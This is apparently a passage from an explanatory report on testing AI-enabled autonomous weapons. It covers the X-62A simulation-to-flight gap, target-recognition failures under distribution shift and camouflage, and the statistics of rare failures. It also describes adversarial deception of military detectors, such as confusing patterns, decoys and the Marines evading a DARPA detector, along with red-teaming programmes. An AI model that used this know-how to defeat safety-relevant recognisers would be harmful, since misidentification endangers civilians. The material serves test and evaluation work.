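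The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulators so that a developer's goals do not influence the evaluation. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated tools instead of letting each programme build its own. Shared tools would save money and receive more scrutiny, but a mistake in a shared model of an enemy radar would affect every weapon that relied on it.

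Schmidt and Guertin (2026), who have both headed the Pentagon's operational test office, warn in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that simulations can give overly optimistic results if nobody checks that they reflect real operations. They want much more simulation but conclude that, with current technology and budgets, it can't fully replace live trials.

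### What changed when the X-62A flew

The best-known public example of moving from simulation to flight is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that AI can fly. It's a test aircraft rather than a weapon, and it carries pilots who can take over. Between December 2022 and September 2023 it made 21 flights for a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The programme ended with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

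The AI practised almost entirely in simulation. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, describes agents (the programs that flew the jet) fighting millions of simulated dogfights a day. The company then tested them on aircraft hardware before any flight. To be ready to fly, an agent was expected to win more than 90 per cent of fights when it started in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10 per cent when it started on the defensive. Engineers also checked how smoothly it flew and how accurately it used the gun. The safety rules included staying above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

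The team met no major problems in the early flights but did "encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to an assessment DARPA (2023) published. In one example from Shield AI, the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. A jet 1,000 metres behind its target and gaining on it at 100 metres per second reaches the 1,000-foot limit in about seven seconds, which leaves little room for error. Test pilots suggested a rule that tied the closing speed to the distance, and the engineers added it to the agent's training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

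Shield AI doesn't explain why the simulations didn't reveal this problem. The simulator may have misrepresented how the jets moved, or the training may not have penalised an approach that pilots considered reckless. The engineers fixed the problem by changing what the agent learned to do, which suggests that the training was at least partly at fault and that a perfect model of the aircraft would not have been enough.

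Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or about 4,800 per flight, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies. Engineers change software to add features and improve what already works as well as to fix errors, so the figure doesn't measure the simulator's errors, but it does show how quickly the team could learn. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes this pace to the aircraft's safety system, which lets engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours.

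Revising the software this quickly helps testers find and fix faults, but it makes the flights weaker evidence about the final version, because the 21 flights tested a series of different programs. If the final version flew only two or three times, the earlier flights are evidence about it only to the extent that the changes did not affect its behaviour. To judge the final version, testers would have to stop changing it long enough to test it.

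Defense One (2024) reports that officials refused to give the ratio of wins to losses in the dogfights, citing national security, although the programme's manager acknowledged that gaps remained between simulated and real tests. Outsiders therefore can't check whether an agent that won 90 per cent of its simulated attacks did nearly as well in the air.

The dogfights also left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not at the time use real-world sensors, face jamming or similar interference, or fight uncooperative opponents. More recent tests have begun to add real sensors. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the Air Force Test Pilot School flew the jet with an infrared sensor that passed information to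 the AI. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the sensor, reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. The target was a crewed T-38 training jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Intercepting a friendly trainer is much easier than finding an enemy who is trying to hide or deceive the sensor.

The test school has also begun to measure the gap between simulation and flight more systematically. In a separate series of more than 100 test points, students flew agents that had learned to evade missiles in an F-16 simulator, and tested algorithms that measure how closely a flight matches the simulation. Defence Industry Europe reports that what the agents had learned carried over consistently to flight. These algorithms could be useful even when a flight succeeds, because an agent can win a fight in a way the simulator did not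 predict, which would cast doubt on all the simulator's other results.

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that research on long-range air combat is still mostly about one-on-one fights. It also argues that more of what an agent learns carries over to real flight when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to real ones. But even in a realistic simulation, an agent that has faced only one opponent at a time has had no practice telling friends from enemies among many aircraft.

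### What a search cannot establish

A search that finds no failure may have missed one. Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found no failure in 82 of them. They point out that either no failure was reachable from those starting positions or the search missed it. If more computing time still turned up no failure, the first explanation would be more plausible but not proven.

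A search that finds failures doesn't show how common they are. The 18 failures in 100 encounters don't give ACAS X's usual failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision and the program then searched for ways to cause one. A thousand random simulated flights in typical conditions would give a much better estimate of that rate, though they would be much worse for finding rare faults.

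A search can't find a failure that the simulator can't represent. If the simulated Tornado's IFF always has power, the search can't show what happens when the power fails without a warning. Testers can reduce this problem by checking whether the simulator can reproduce each failure listed in the hazard analysis. If it can't reproduce one, they have to extend the simulator or test for that failure on real equipment.

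## How is target recognition tested against unfamiliar scenes and deception?

Simulated vehicles rarely look exactly like real ones, so testers also try a weapon's recognition software on real images. They use *held-out data*, images that the engineers kept out of training. Software can do well on its training images by memorising them, so testers need new images to find out whether it has learned something more general. The Department of Defense advises testers to keep the test images independent of the training images and to update them as threats change.

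Two frames of drone video shot a second apart are almost the same picture, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the score partly measures memorization. Testers can keep the two sets independent by reserving whole flights, places or individual vehicles for the test set.

### What the scores mean

A recogniser's *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of real targets that it finds. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of other objects that it mistakes for targets. Neither number tells a commander how far to trust an alert. That depends on the *precision*, the share of alerts that are real targets, which in turn depends on how common targets are. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

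precision = *pD* ÷ (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Take a recogniser that finds 95 per cent of radars and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for radars:

| | Half of the objects are radars | One object in 200 is a radar |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Radars | 500 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 475 | 95 |
| False alerts | 10 | 398 |
| Precision | 98% | 19% |

In the second column, other vehicles are so common that they set off four times as many alerts as the radars do. To reach 90 per cent precision there, the recogniser could mistake only about one other vehicle in 1,900 for a radar. Test sets often contain far more targets than a real search area would, so measured precision can be much too high.

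*Accuracy*, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide when targets are rare. This recogniser would be 98 per cent accurate in the second case, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.5 per cent accurate.

Many recognisers also give a confidence score with each answer. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90 per cent of detections scored at 0.9 are correct. Testers check this by grouping detections by score and counting the correct ones in each group. Calibration can fail when radars are rarer than they were in the tests, even if the vehicles look exactly the same. If half of the test objects were radars, a calibrated score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that an object was a radar. Where other vehicles outnumber radars by 199 to 1, the same score means odds of 19 to 199, or about a 9 per cent chance.

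Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as *mean average precision* (mAP). The detector has to draw a box around each vehicle and name its type. The researchers lower the threshold step by step, so the detector finds more vehicles but makes more mistakes, and average the precision along the way. They then average the results over vehicle types and over stricter and looser rules for how well the box must fit. A perfect score is 100. The mAP is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not give the false-alarm rate at the one threshold a weapon uses.

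### Unfamiliar scenes and sensors

All these scores can fall sharply under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. The US Air Force described an example in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, an experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor with a slanted view. It then had to find several missiles using a different sensor, which looked almost straight down. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 per cent.

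The false confidence was worse than the low accuracy, because a weapon can hold its fire when its confidence is low. Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment can't show which change caused the poor results. The program is also at least five years old.

Newer recognisers have similar weaknesses. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested neural networks on images from synthetic aperture radar, which uses radar echoes to picture the ground in any weather. On MSTAR, a standard set of images of ten military vehicles, a network identified 99 per cent correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every training and test image. The network still got 73 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing, evidently because the ground around the vehicles differed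 in ways that helped identify them. Researchers have known about this problem with MSTAR since 2004.

A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. A network that Shaya trained on images from sandstone and bare soil correctly identified 97 per cent of held-out vehicles from those places, but only 23 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Showing it only the vehicles raised the second figure to 31 per cent. The background caused some of the loss in accuracy, but most of it had another cause. Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the data, found that no single method handled every change of conditions.

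The blanking test is easy to run, and a weapon programme could copy it. The engineers of the Tern, the invented radar-hunting munition, could blank out the radar in every photograph, then train and test the classifier again. If it still scored well above chance, they would know that it could classify the photographs using cues other than the radar itself.

Changes in the angle of view caused further errors. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya also tested a situation that armies are likely to face, in which the training set includes images of most vehicle types from the relevant angle but lacks them for a few. At a 45-degree gap, the network classified only 9 per cent of the images of those few types correctly, and labelled about 90 per cent as types it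 had been trained on from that angle. It had to choose from 40 labels with no "unknown" option, so a weapon with that option might do better. Without it, an unfamiliar civilian lorry could easily be classified as a military one.

Shaya's results support the claim by ARI, an advocacy group, that a targeting model moved to a new theatre will give confident wrong answers. ARI also argues that neither the system nor its operator can flag these errors at the time. That is too strong, because a radar's angle of view is always known and software can compare it with the angles in the training set. Shaya suggests passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. An autonomous weapon with no analyst could decline to attack, but it would need a similar check for each kind of change, and changes of scenery are harder to measure than angles.

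Detection can also get worse when the camera's height changes. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared images, mostly from drones flying 40 to 120 metres up. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 63 on held-out images from the same collections, 51 on a new collection with a similar view, and 26 on a new collection taken from 5 to 20 metres up.

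The fall from 63 to 26 somewhat overstates the effect of the shift, because the last collection is itself difficult. The detector scored only 52 even after the researchers added real infrared images from that collection to the training set, so the gap between 52 and 26, about 26 points, is a fairer estimate of the loss. Training with colour photographs of the new scenes, converted by software into greyscale and imitation infrared, recovered more than half of that loss. This could help an army that has ordinary photographs of an area but no infrared ones. However, the detector only had to find vehicles, not tell military ones from civilian ones.

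### Camouflage and bad weather

Another TNO team tested a detector on camouflaged military vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained it on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage. Its mAP fell from 87 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles to 57 on real photographs of vehicles under foliage, nets or special coverings. The photographs of camouflaged vehicles were mostly close-ups from the ground, in which the vehicles were still easy to see. The main difficulty was telling similar types apart.

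The mAP does not capture how much the consequences of such mistakes can differ. The camouflaged vehicles included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2. If a German crew's munition mistook a T-90 for a Leopard, the crew would lose a target, but the reverse mistake could destroy a friendly tank. Testers would need a table showing how often the detector mistakes each type of vehicle for each of the others.

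The team then used image-editing software to add imitation camouflage to some of the training photographs, which raised the mAP on real camouflage from 57 to 70. Simply drawing black bars across the photographs raised it to 63, so part of the problem was that the detector had not been trained on partly hidden vehicles. The gains were largest for foliage and nets. For multi-spectral camouflage, which the software imitated badly, the score fell from 75 to 71, although results varied about that much between runs. The camouflaged test set had only 303 images, so these figures are rough.

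*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) measures how recognition accuracy changes as more of the vehicle is hidden, as it might be by smoke, dust or leaves. This is more informative than testing at one level of cover, because two recognisers that both identify 95 per cent of fully visible vehicles could differ widely when half of each vehicle is hidden, with one still identifying 85 per cent and the other only 40 per cent.

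Bad weather is harder to test because researchers have fewer pictures of it. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) finds that datasets for training software to detect drones often lack enough bad weather and seasonal variety. Researchers can generate the missing images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes using synthetic images as a "probe". Testers can add fog to a scene while keeping everything else the same, to measure the effect of fog alone. Like any simulation, the synthetic fog would need to be validated against real fog.

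The few public figures from military use are also poor. Maven is an American system that helps analysts find targets. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, it identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Maven's current software may well be better. In 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting caught less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

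### Measuring resistance to deception

An enemy might design nets to defeat a particular detector, unlike those in TNO's photographs. In a trial reported in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking in front of a detector from DARPA's Squad X programme to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot that carried it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a stripped fir tree. The detector found none of the eight.

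The system had learned to recognise people walking, and little else. Paul Scharre, who tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, said that the result did not represent what AI could do even in 2023. The trial is still a good model for testers, because the participants had a clear goal and were free to choose their own methods. In one day, it revealed a weakness that testing on more footage of walking Marines would not have revealed.

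More formal tests compare performance with and without the deception. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 vehicles normally, 80 when a plain sheet covers part of each one, and 30 when the sheet carries a pattern designed to confuse the software. The sheet accounts for 10 of the lost detections and the pattern for another 50. Without the plain-sheet test, testers could not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the vehicle.

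If engineers then train the detector on that pattern, it might find 85 vehicles. Before they rely on that result, a red team should design a new pattern against the improved detector. If the detector then finds only 40, the defence works mainly against an enemy who does not adapt to it.

Tests against decoys need to count false alarms instead of misses. Suppose a munition accepts 90 per cent of real radars and 60 per cent of dummies, and the enemy sets out nine dummies for every radar. For each radar present, it would accept an average of 0.9 radars and 5.4 dummies, so only one dive in seven would be at a real radar. In a trial with equal numbers of radars and dummies, the share would be three in five. None of the TNO or radar-image experiments included decoys, so they provide little evidence about this problem.

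Disguise can also make something dangerous look harmless. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests a way to detect disguised drone boats by checking whether a boat moves like the kind of vessel it appears to be. The test combines recordings of harmless boats with simulated attack runs. Under this check, attackers had to either limit how they moved or accept a greater risk of detection. The method still needs live trials before anyone relies on it. The researchers withheld some of their trained models to avoid helping attackers.

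DARPA's GARD programme tried to improve how researchers test such defences. The programme's summary, *GARD*, says that defences tended to work only against particular attacks and that tests often used simple measures with little relevance to security. GARD's researchers built Armory, a public testbed for repeating the same scenario against many attacks. They also released a set of images for studying how well physical patches fool detectors. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, gave the example of a sticker that might make software label a tank as a school bus. The opposite mistake would be far worse, because it could lead a weapon to attack a school bus.

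Laboratory attacks may not work as well in the field. Researchers usually control the data and can see inside the model, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out, while an enemy may be able to do neither. But Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's newer SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the sensors, data links and surroundings are vulnerable as well as the model. A weapon could therefore pass every test of its recogniser and still fail because someone tampered with its data.

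DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build a red team that attacks complete systems under battlefield conditions. Its two-year plan starts with four months of preparation and nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, then repeats the exercises with drones. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, such as a drone's colour and thermal cameras. It also receives more information about the system in some tests than in others, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This variation can show whether an attack requires access to the model's code, and therefore whether keeping the code secret would help prevent it. No results from SABER appear to be public yet, and DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

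### Can a test score surrender?

In all these tests, the testers know whether each object is a radar, a truck or a dummy. Some legal categories are less clear. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender, or whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

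Tests can arguably cover at least part of the problem of recognising surrender and injury. Soldiers also judge surrender by what they can see, such as raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white flag. Testers could film actors from the weapon's point of view, have lawyers and experienced soldiers label the scenes, and count how often the software recognises a clear surrender. They could then compare the results with those of human operators, who also make mistakes, watching the same films. Injury is partly measurable too. In a DARPA competition, teams wrote algorithms to find physiological signs of injury that could predict whether someone needs life-saving treatment.

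But medical need is not the legal test. A seriously wounded soldier may still be shooting, and one with a lighter wound may be unconscious. From a drone, a man lying still beside a rifle might look the same whether he is dead, helpless or waiting to fire, so the people labelling the films would have to guess too. If two panels of lawyers agreed on only 85 per cent of the scenes, a program that matched one panel 95 per cent of the time would largely have learned that panel's opinions.

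A weapon could hold its fire whenever there is any doubt, and testers could measure how often it did so. That would protect more people, but it would also give the enemy a reason to fake surrender, just as the Tern's abort rule gave the enemy a reason to park civilian cars beside its radars. Engineers might then come under pressure to make the weapon require clearer signs of surrender before holding fire, which would put people who were really surrendering at greater risk.

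Tests are better at ruling a weapon out than at approving it. Software that misses obvious surrenders in good light is clearly unfit to attack people, but it may still miss less obvious ones even if it passes that test. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to military objects would avoid much of this difficulty, but tank crews can surrender too, and software trained only to find tanks may not recognise people climbing out with their hands up.

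## How much does a clean test record prove about rare failures?

A weapon that passes every trial may fail only rarely, or it may fail fairly often and have been lucky. Luck becomes less plausible as the weapon passes more trials, and simple arithmetic gives the number of trials needed to rule out a particular failure rate.

### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the chance that the weapon fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* in a row is

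(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A weapon that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of passing ten trials in a row, but less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 59. After 59 clean trials, testers can therefore rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more "with 95 per cent confidence". For any other rate, they need an *n* large enough to bring (1 − *p*)ⁿ down to 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

That comes to 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. When the rate *p* is small, 3 ÷ *p* is a good approximation.

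The 95 per cent means that a weapon with a failure rate at the limit would pass a test this long no more than one time in 20. It is not the chance that the weapon is good enough. The table rearranges the formula to give the highest failure rate that a clean record does not rule out.

| Clean trials | Worst failure rate still compatible | Failures in 1,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 451 |
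| 20 | 14% | 139 |
| 59 | just under 5% | nearly 50 |
| 299 | 1% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

A test this strict also rejects many good weapons. One that fails only 1 per cent of the time has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. Testers can agree beforehand to allow one failure, but they then need 93 trials to rule out the same 5 per cent failure rate. They can't start again after each failure until they get 59 clean trials in a row, because a weapon with a 5 per cent failure rate would eventually manage that, after about 390 trials on average.

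### How many shots a programme fires

The US Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) uses its own sensors to find and identify a ship after launch. *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, the fiscal 2024 review of the missile by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), records five firings: four together at a moving target in March and one in July. DOT&E's reviews for 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2022 describe about 15 more. Even if all 20 missiles worked perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Only about seven were the upgraded version, LRASM 1.1, and seven perfect shots would leave a limit of 35 per cent. Any successful shots in the years between would lower these limits, but it would take 39 more to reach the 59 needed to show a failure rate below 5 per cent.

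The four missiles in the March salvo also shared a target, a day and a stretch of sea, so they were not really four independent trials. DOT&E found that LRASM 1.1 could hit its target in "benign conditions" but that there was too little data to judge its effectiveness. The Navy had fielded the missile in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began.

The AARGM-ER, an air-launched missile that homes in on radars, has even less test data for fiscal year 2025. According to DOT&E, the programme attempted three shots that year and completed one successfully. At 95 per cent confidence, one success in three is compatible with any success rate from about 1 to 91 per cent.

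Engineers can run some trials without a launch by having an aircraft carry the invented Tern past civilian trucks and recording how its classifier labels each one. If it classifies 2,995 trucks without a mistake, they can rule out an error rate of one in a thousand or higher with 95 per cent confidence. But a rate just below that would still give about a 33 per cent chance of a mistaken dive in a search box with 400 trucks. To be equally confident that the chance is below 1 per cent per flight, they would need about 119,000 trucks without a mistake.

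The testers would also need different trucks. Filming 60 trucks 50 times each gives them 3,000 passes, but a classifier that mistakes a particular truck for a radar once may well do so every time. In that case they have only 60 independent trials, enough to rule out an error rate of 5 per cent but not 0.1 per cent.

### Faults that every copy shares

Every copy of a weapon runs the same software, so conditions that make one copy fail can make them all fail, whereas fuzes and engines mostly break one at a time. The dozen or more drone boats that stopped during the exercise off California in May 2025 all ran the same software.

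Two fleets of 100 Terns can have the same average failure rate of 1 per cent but different risks. In the first fleet, the Terns fail independently. When all 100 fly, about one fails, and the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in a million. The second fleet has a navigation fault that appears on one day in 100 and makes every Tern fail, so its commander will occasionally lose an entire attack. If the shared fault made Terns mistake trucks for radars, all 100 could dive on trucks on the same day.

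The second fleet's fault is also much harder to find. If testers fly 12 Terns a day for five days, they have a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure in the first fleet. In the second, they will see one only if a bad day falls during those five days, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent. To rule out a fault that appears on one day in 100, they would need 299 clean days, however many Terns they flew on each.

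One possible remedy is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the versions can share errors. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why nobody should rely on that figure. In one experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, two classifiers from different companies might both misclassify a half-hidden truck at dusk.

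Testing can't easily confirm that versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, yet the system would fail more than 300 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently.

### Why nobody can test for extreme reliability

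Butler and Finelli worked at NASA and were mainly concerned with software that controls aircraft. Regulators commonly want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such system each would have about a 10 per cent chance of a failure over 30 years, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds.

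Butler and Finelli took a similar target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated how long testers would wait on average to see a single failure. The wait would be 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running day and night.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. Suppose that all anyone knows about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

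*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. Testers would need to observe a billion hours without a failure before the program had an even chance of running a billion more.

Extremely reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were from many copies in use, not from tests beforehand.

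Most weapons have less demanding safety targets. Military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, partly because the simplest and safest design may be easy for the enemy to defeat. Reliability is still worth measuring, even though the most demanding targets are hard to verify. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

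Testing an air-defence system that watches friendly aircraft all day is closer to the problem in civil aviation. American Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights over Iraq in 2003. To rule out a rate that high, testers would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights past the system without a shootdown, which is more than the coalition flew in the war. Counting more common faults, such as misclassified tracks, takes far fewer flights, but testers can estimate the risk of a shootdown from those counts only if they know how often such faults lead to one.

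### What driverless cars have shown

The same arithmetic applies to cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do at least as well, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

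RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until many were on the roads, which is roughly what happened. By June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost the same distance as in the RAND calculation. It reports about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. A study by an insurers' research body, described in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, similarly found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

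Common outcomes could be measured long before rare ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that 7.1 million miles were enough to show an 80 per cent reduction in the rate of crashes with injuries. After 56.7 million, researchers could compare 11 types of crash. Deaths are still hard to measure, because even at the human rate one would expect only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo's headline figures combine them with serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that test drives could not settle the question of deaths in advance, though fleet data have since shown a good deal about injuries.

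A munition can't build up a record in the same way, because it normally flies once. Armies could collect data from wartime use, but there may be no way to check what each munition hit.

### Adding what testers already know

Testers usually know something about a weapon before its first trial. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for combining data from separate test events and describes plans to use contractors' own tests as well. *Bayesian* statistics is one way to do this. Testers begin with a *prior*, which weights each possible failure rate by how plausible it seems, and they update the weights after each trial.

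Imagine that an older version of the Tern flew 240 times without a failure, and the new version has now flown 59 times without one. The buyers want to know how likely it is that the new version fails less than 1 per cent of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before any flights, treat every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible.
2. A Tern with failure rate *p* completes a flight with probability 1 − *p*, so each clean flight multiplies the weight on *p* by 1 − *p*. After *m* old flights and *n* new ones, the weight is (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ.
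3. Add up the weight on every rate above a limit *L* and divide by the total. The result is (1 − *L*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁺¹, which is the probability that the Tern is worse than the limit.

If the testers ignore the old flights, the probability that the new Tern is worse than 1 per cent is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

and they can be only 45 per cent sure that it meets the target. If they count the old flights in full, the probability is

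0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and they can be 95 per cent sure, which would otherwise have taken about 300 new flights.

The old flights alone would have made the testers 91 per cent sure before the new version flew, and the 59 new flights added only four percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect at higher reliability. Someone who gives even odds of a million hours without failure after only 1,000 hours of testing must have held essentially that belief before testing began.

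Testers who count the old flights in full assume that the new version fails no more often than the old one. If the new Tern has a different camera, the testers might count each old flight as half a flight, which lowers their confidence to 84 per cent. But the half is a judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The AARGM-ER is a real example of this problem. DOT&E complains that the missile's test strategy does not account properly for planned changes to hardware and software between production batches.

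A manufacturer's good reputation does not justify skipping the trials of its next weapon. If the company's last eight weapons all met their reliability targets and nothing else is known, a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next one a 90 per cent chance of doing so, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of buying a bad weapon.

Experts may also be unable to supply a complete prior. An engineer might say only that there is a 91 per cent chance that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The most pessimistic reading is that there is a 9 per cent chance that the weapon always fails, which gives an average failure rate of about 10 per cent. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to draw cautious conclusions from such limited beliefs. One clean trial would rule out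 a weapon that always fails, but it would take many more to rule out one that fails 2 per cent of the time.

### Making rare conditions common in a simulator

*Importance sampling* lets engineers estimate how often a simulated failure would happen in use. They make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then correct the estimate for that change.

Suppose again that the Tern mistakes trucks for radars only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the truck is carrying a ladder. It gets half of those trucks wrong, and the combination turns up in one pass in 10,000, so the true error rate is one in 20,000. In an ordinary random simulation, engineers would wait 20,000 passes, on average, for each mistake. Instead, they make the combination appear in half of their simulated passes, which is 5,000 times too often, and count each mistake as only 1/5,000 of one. A thousand passes produce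 about 250 mistakes, and the estimate is

250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000. An equally precise estimate from ordinary simulation would take about 6.7 million passes.

The correction depends on knowing how common the conditions are. If a truck with a ladder on a wet road at sunset turns up once in 1,000 passes, the true error rate is ten times the estimate. The simulated Tern also has to misread these trucks about as often as a real one would. And the engineers have to suspect the combination in the first place, which a search can help them do.

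### Extending the curve

Developers normally fix faults as they find them, so the failure rate falls during testing. They can fit a curve, called a *reliability growth* model, to the times between failures and estimate the weapon's current reliability without waiting for a long clean run.

The returns from further testing diminish quickly. Littlewood and Strigini report that one command-and-control system's total running time grew nearly twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, leaving those that rarely appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

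Butler and Finelli tried projecting how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, to see what meeting aviation's targets would take. In one small program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the targets, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

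Growth models generally assume that fixes work, or at least that the bad ones average out. This assumption is dangerous for a safety-critical system, because a bad fix can do more harm than the original fault. It seems especially doubtful for a learned classifier. When engineers retrain the Tern to recognise cement mixers, they change many of its internal numbers at once, and it may start to misidentify fuel tankers that it used to get right. They can retest it on the old images, but to bound its errors in new scenes, the safest course is to start counting tests again from zero.

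### Trials have to come from the conditions of use

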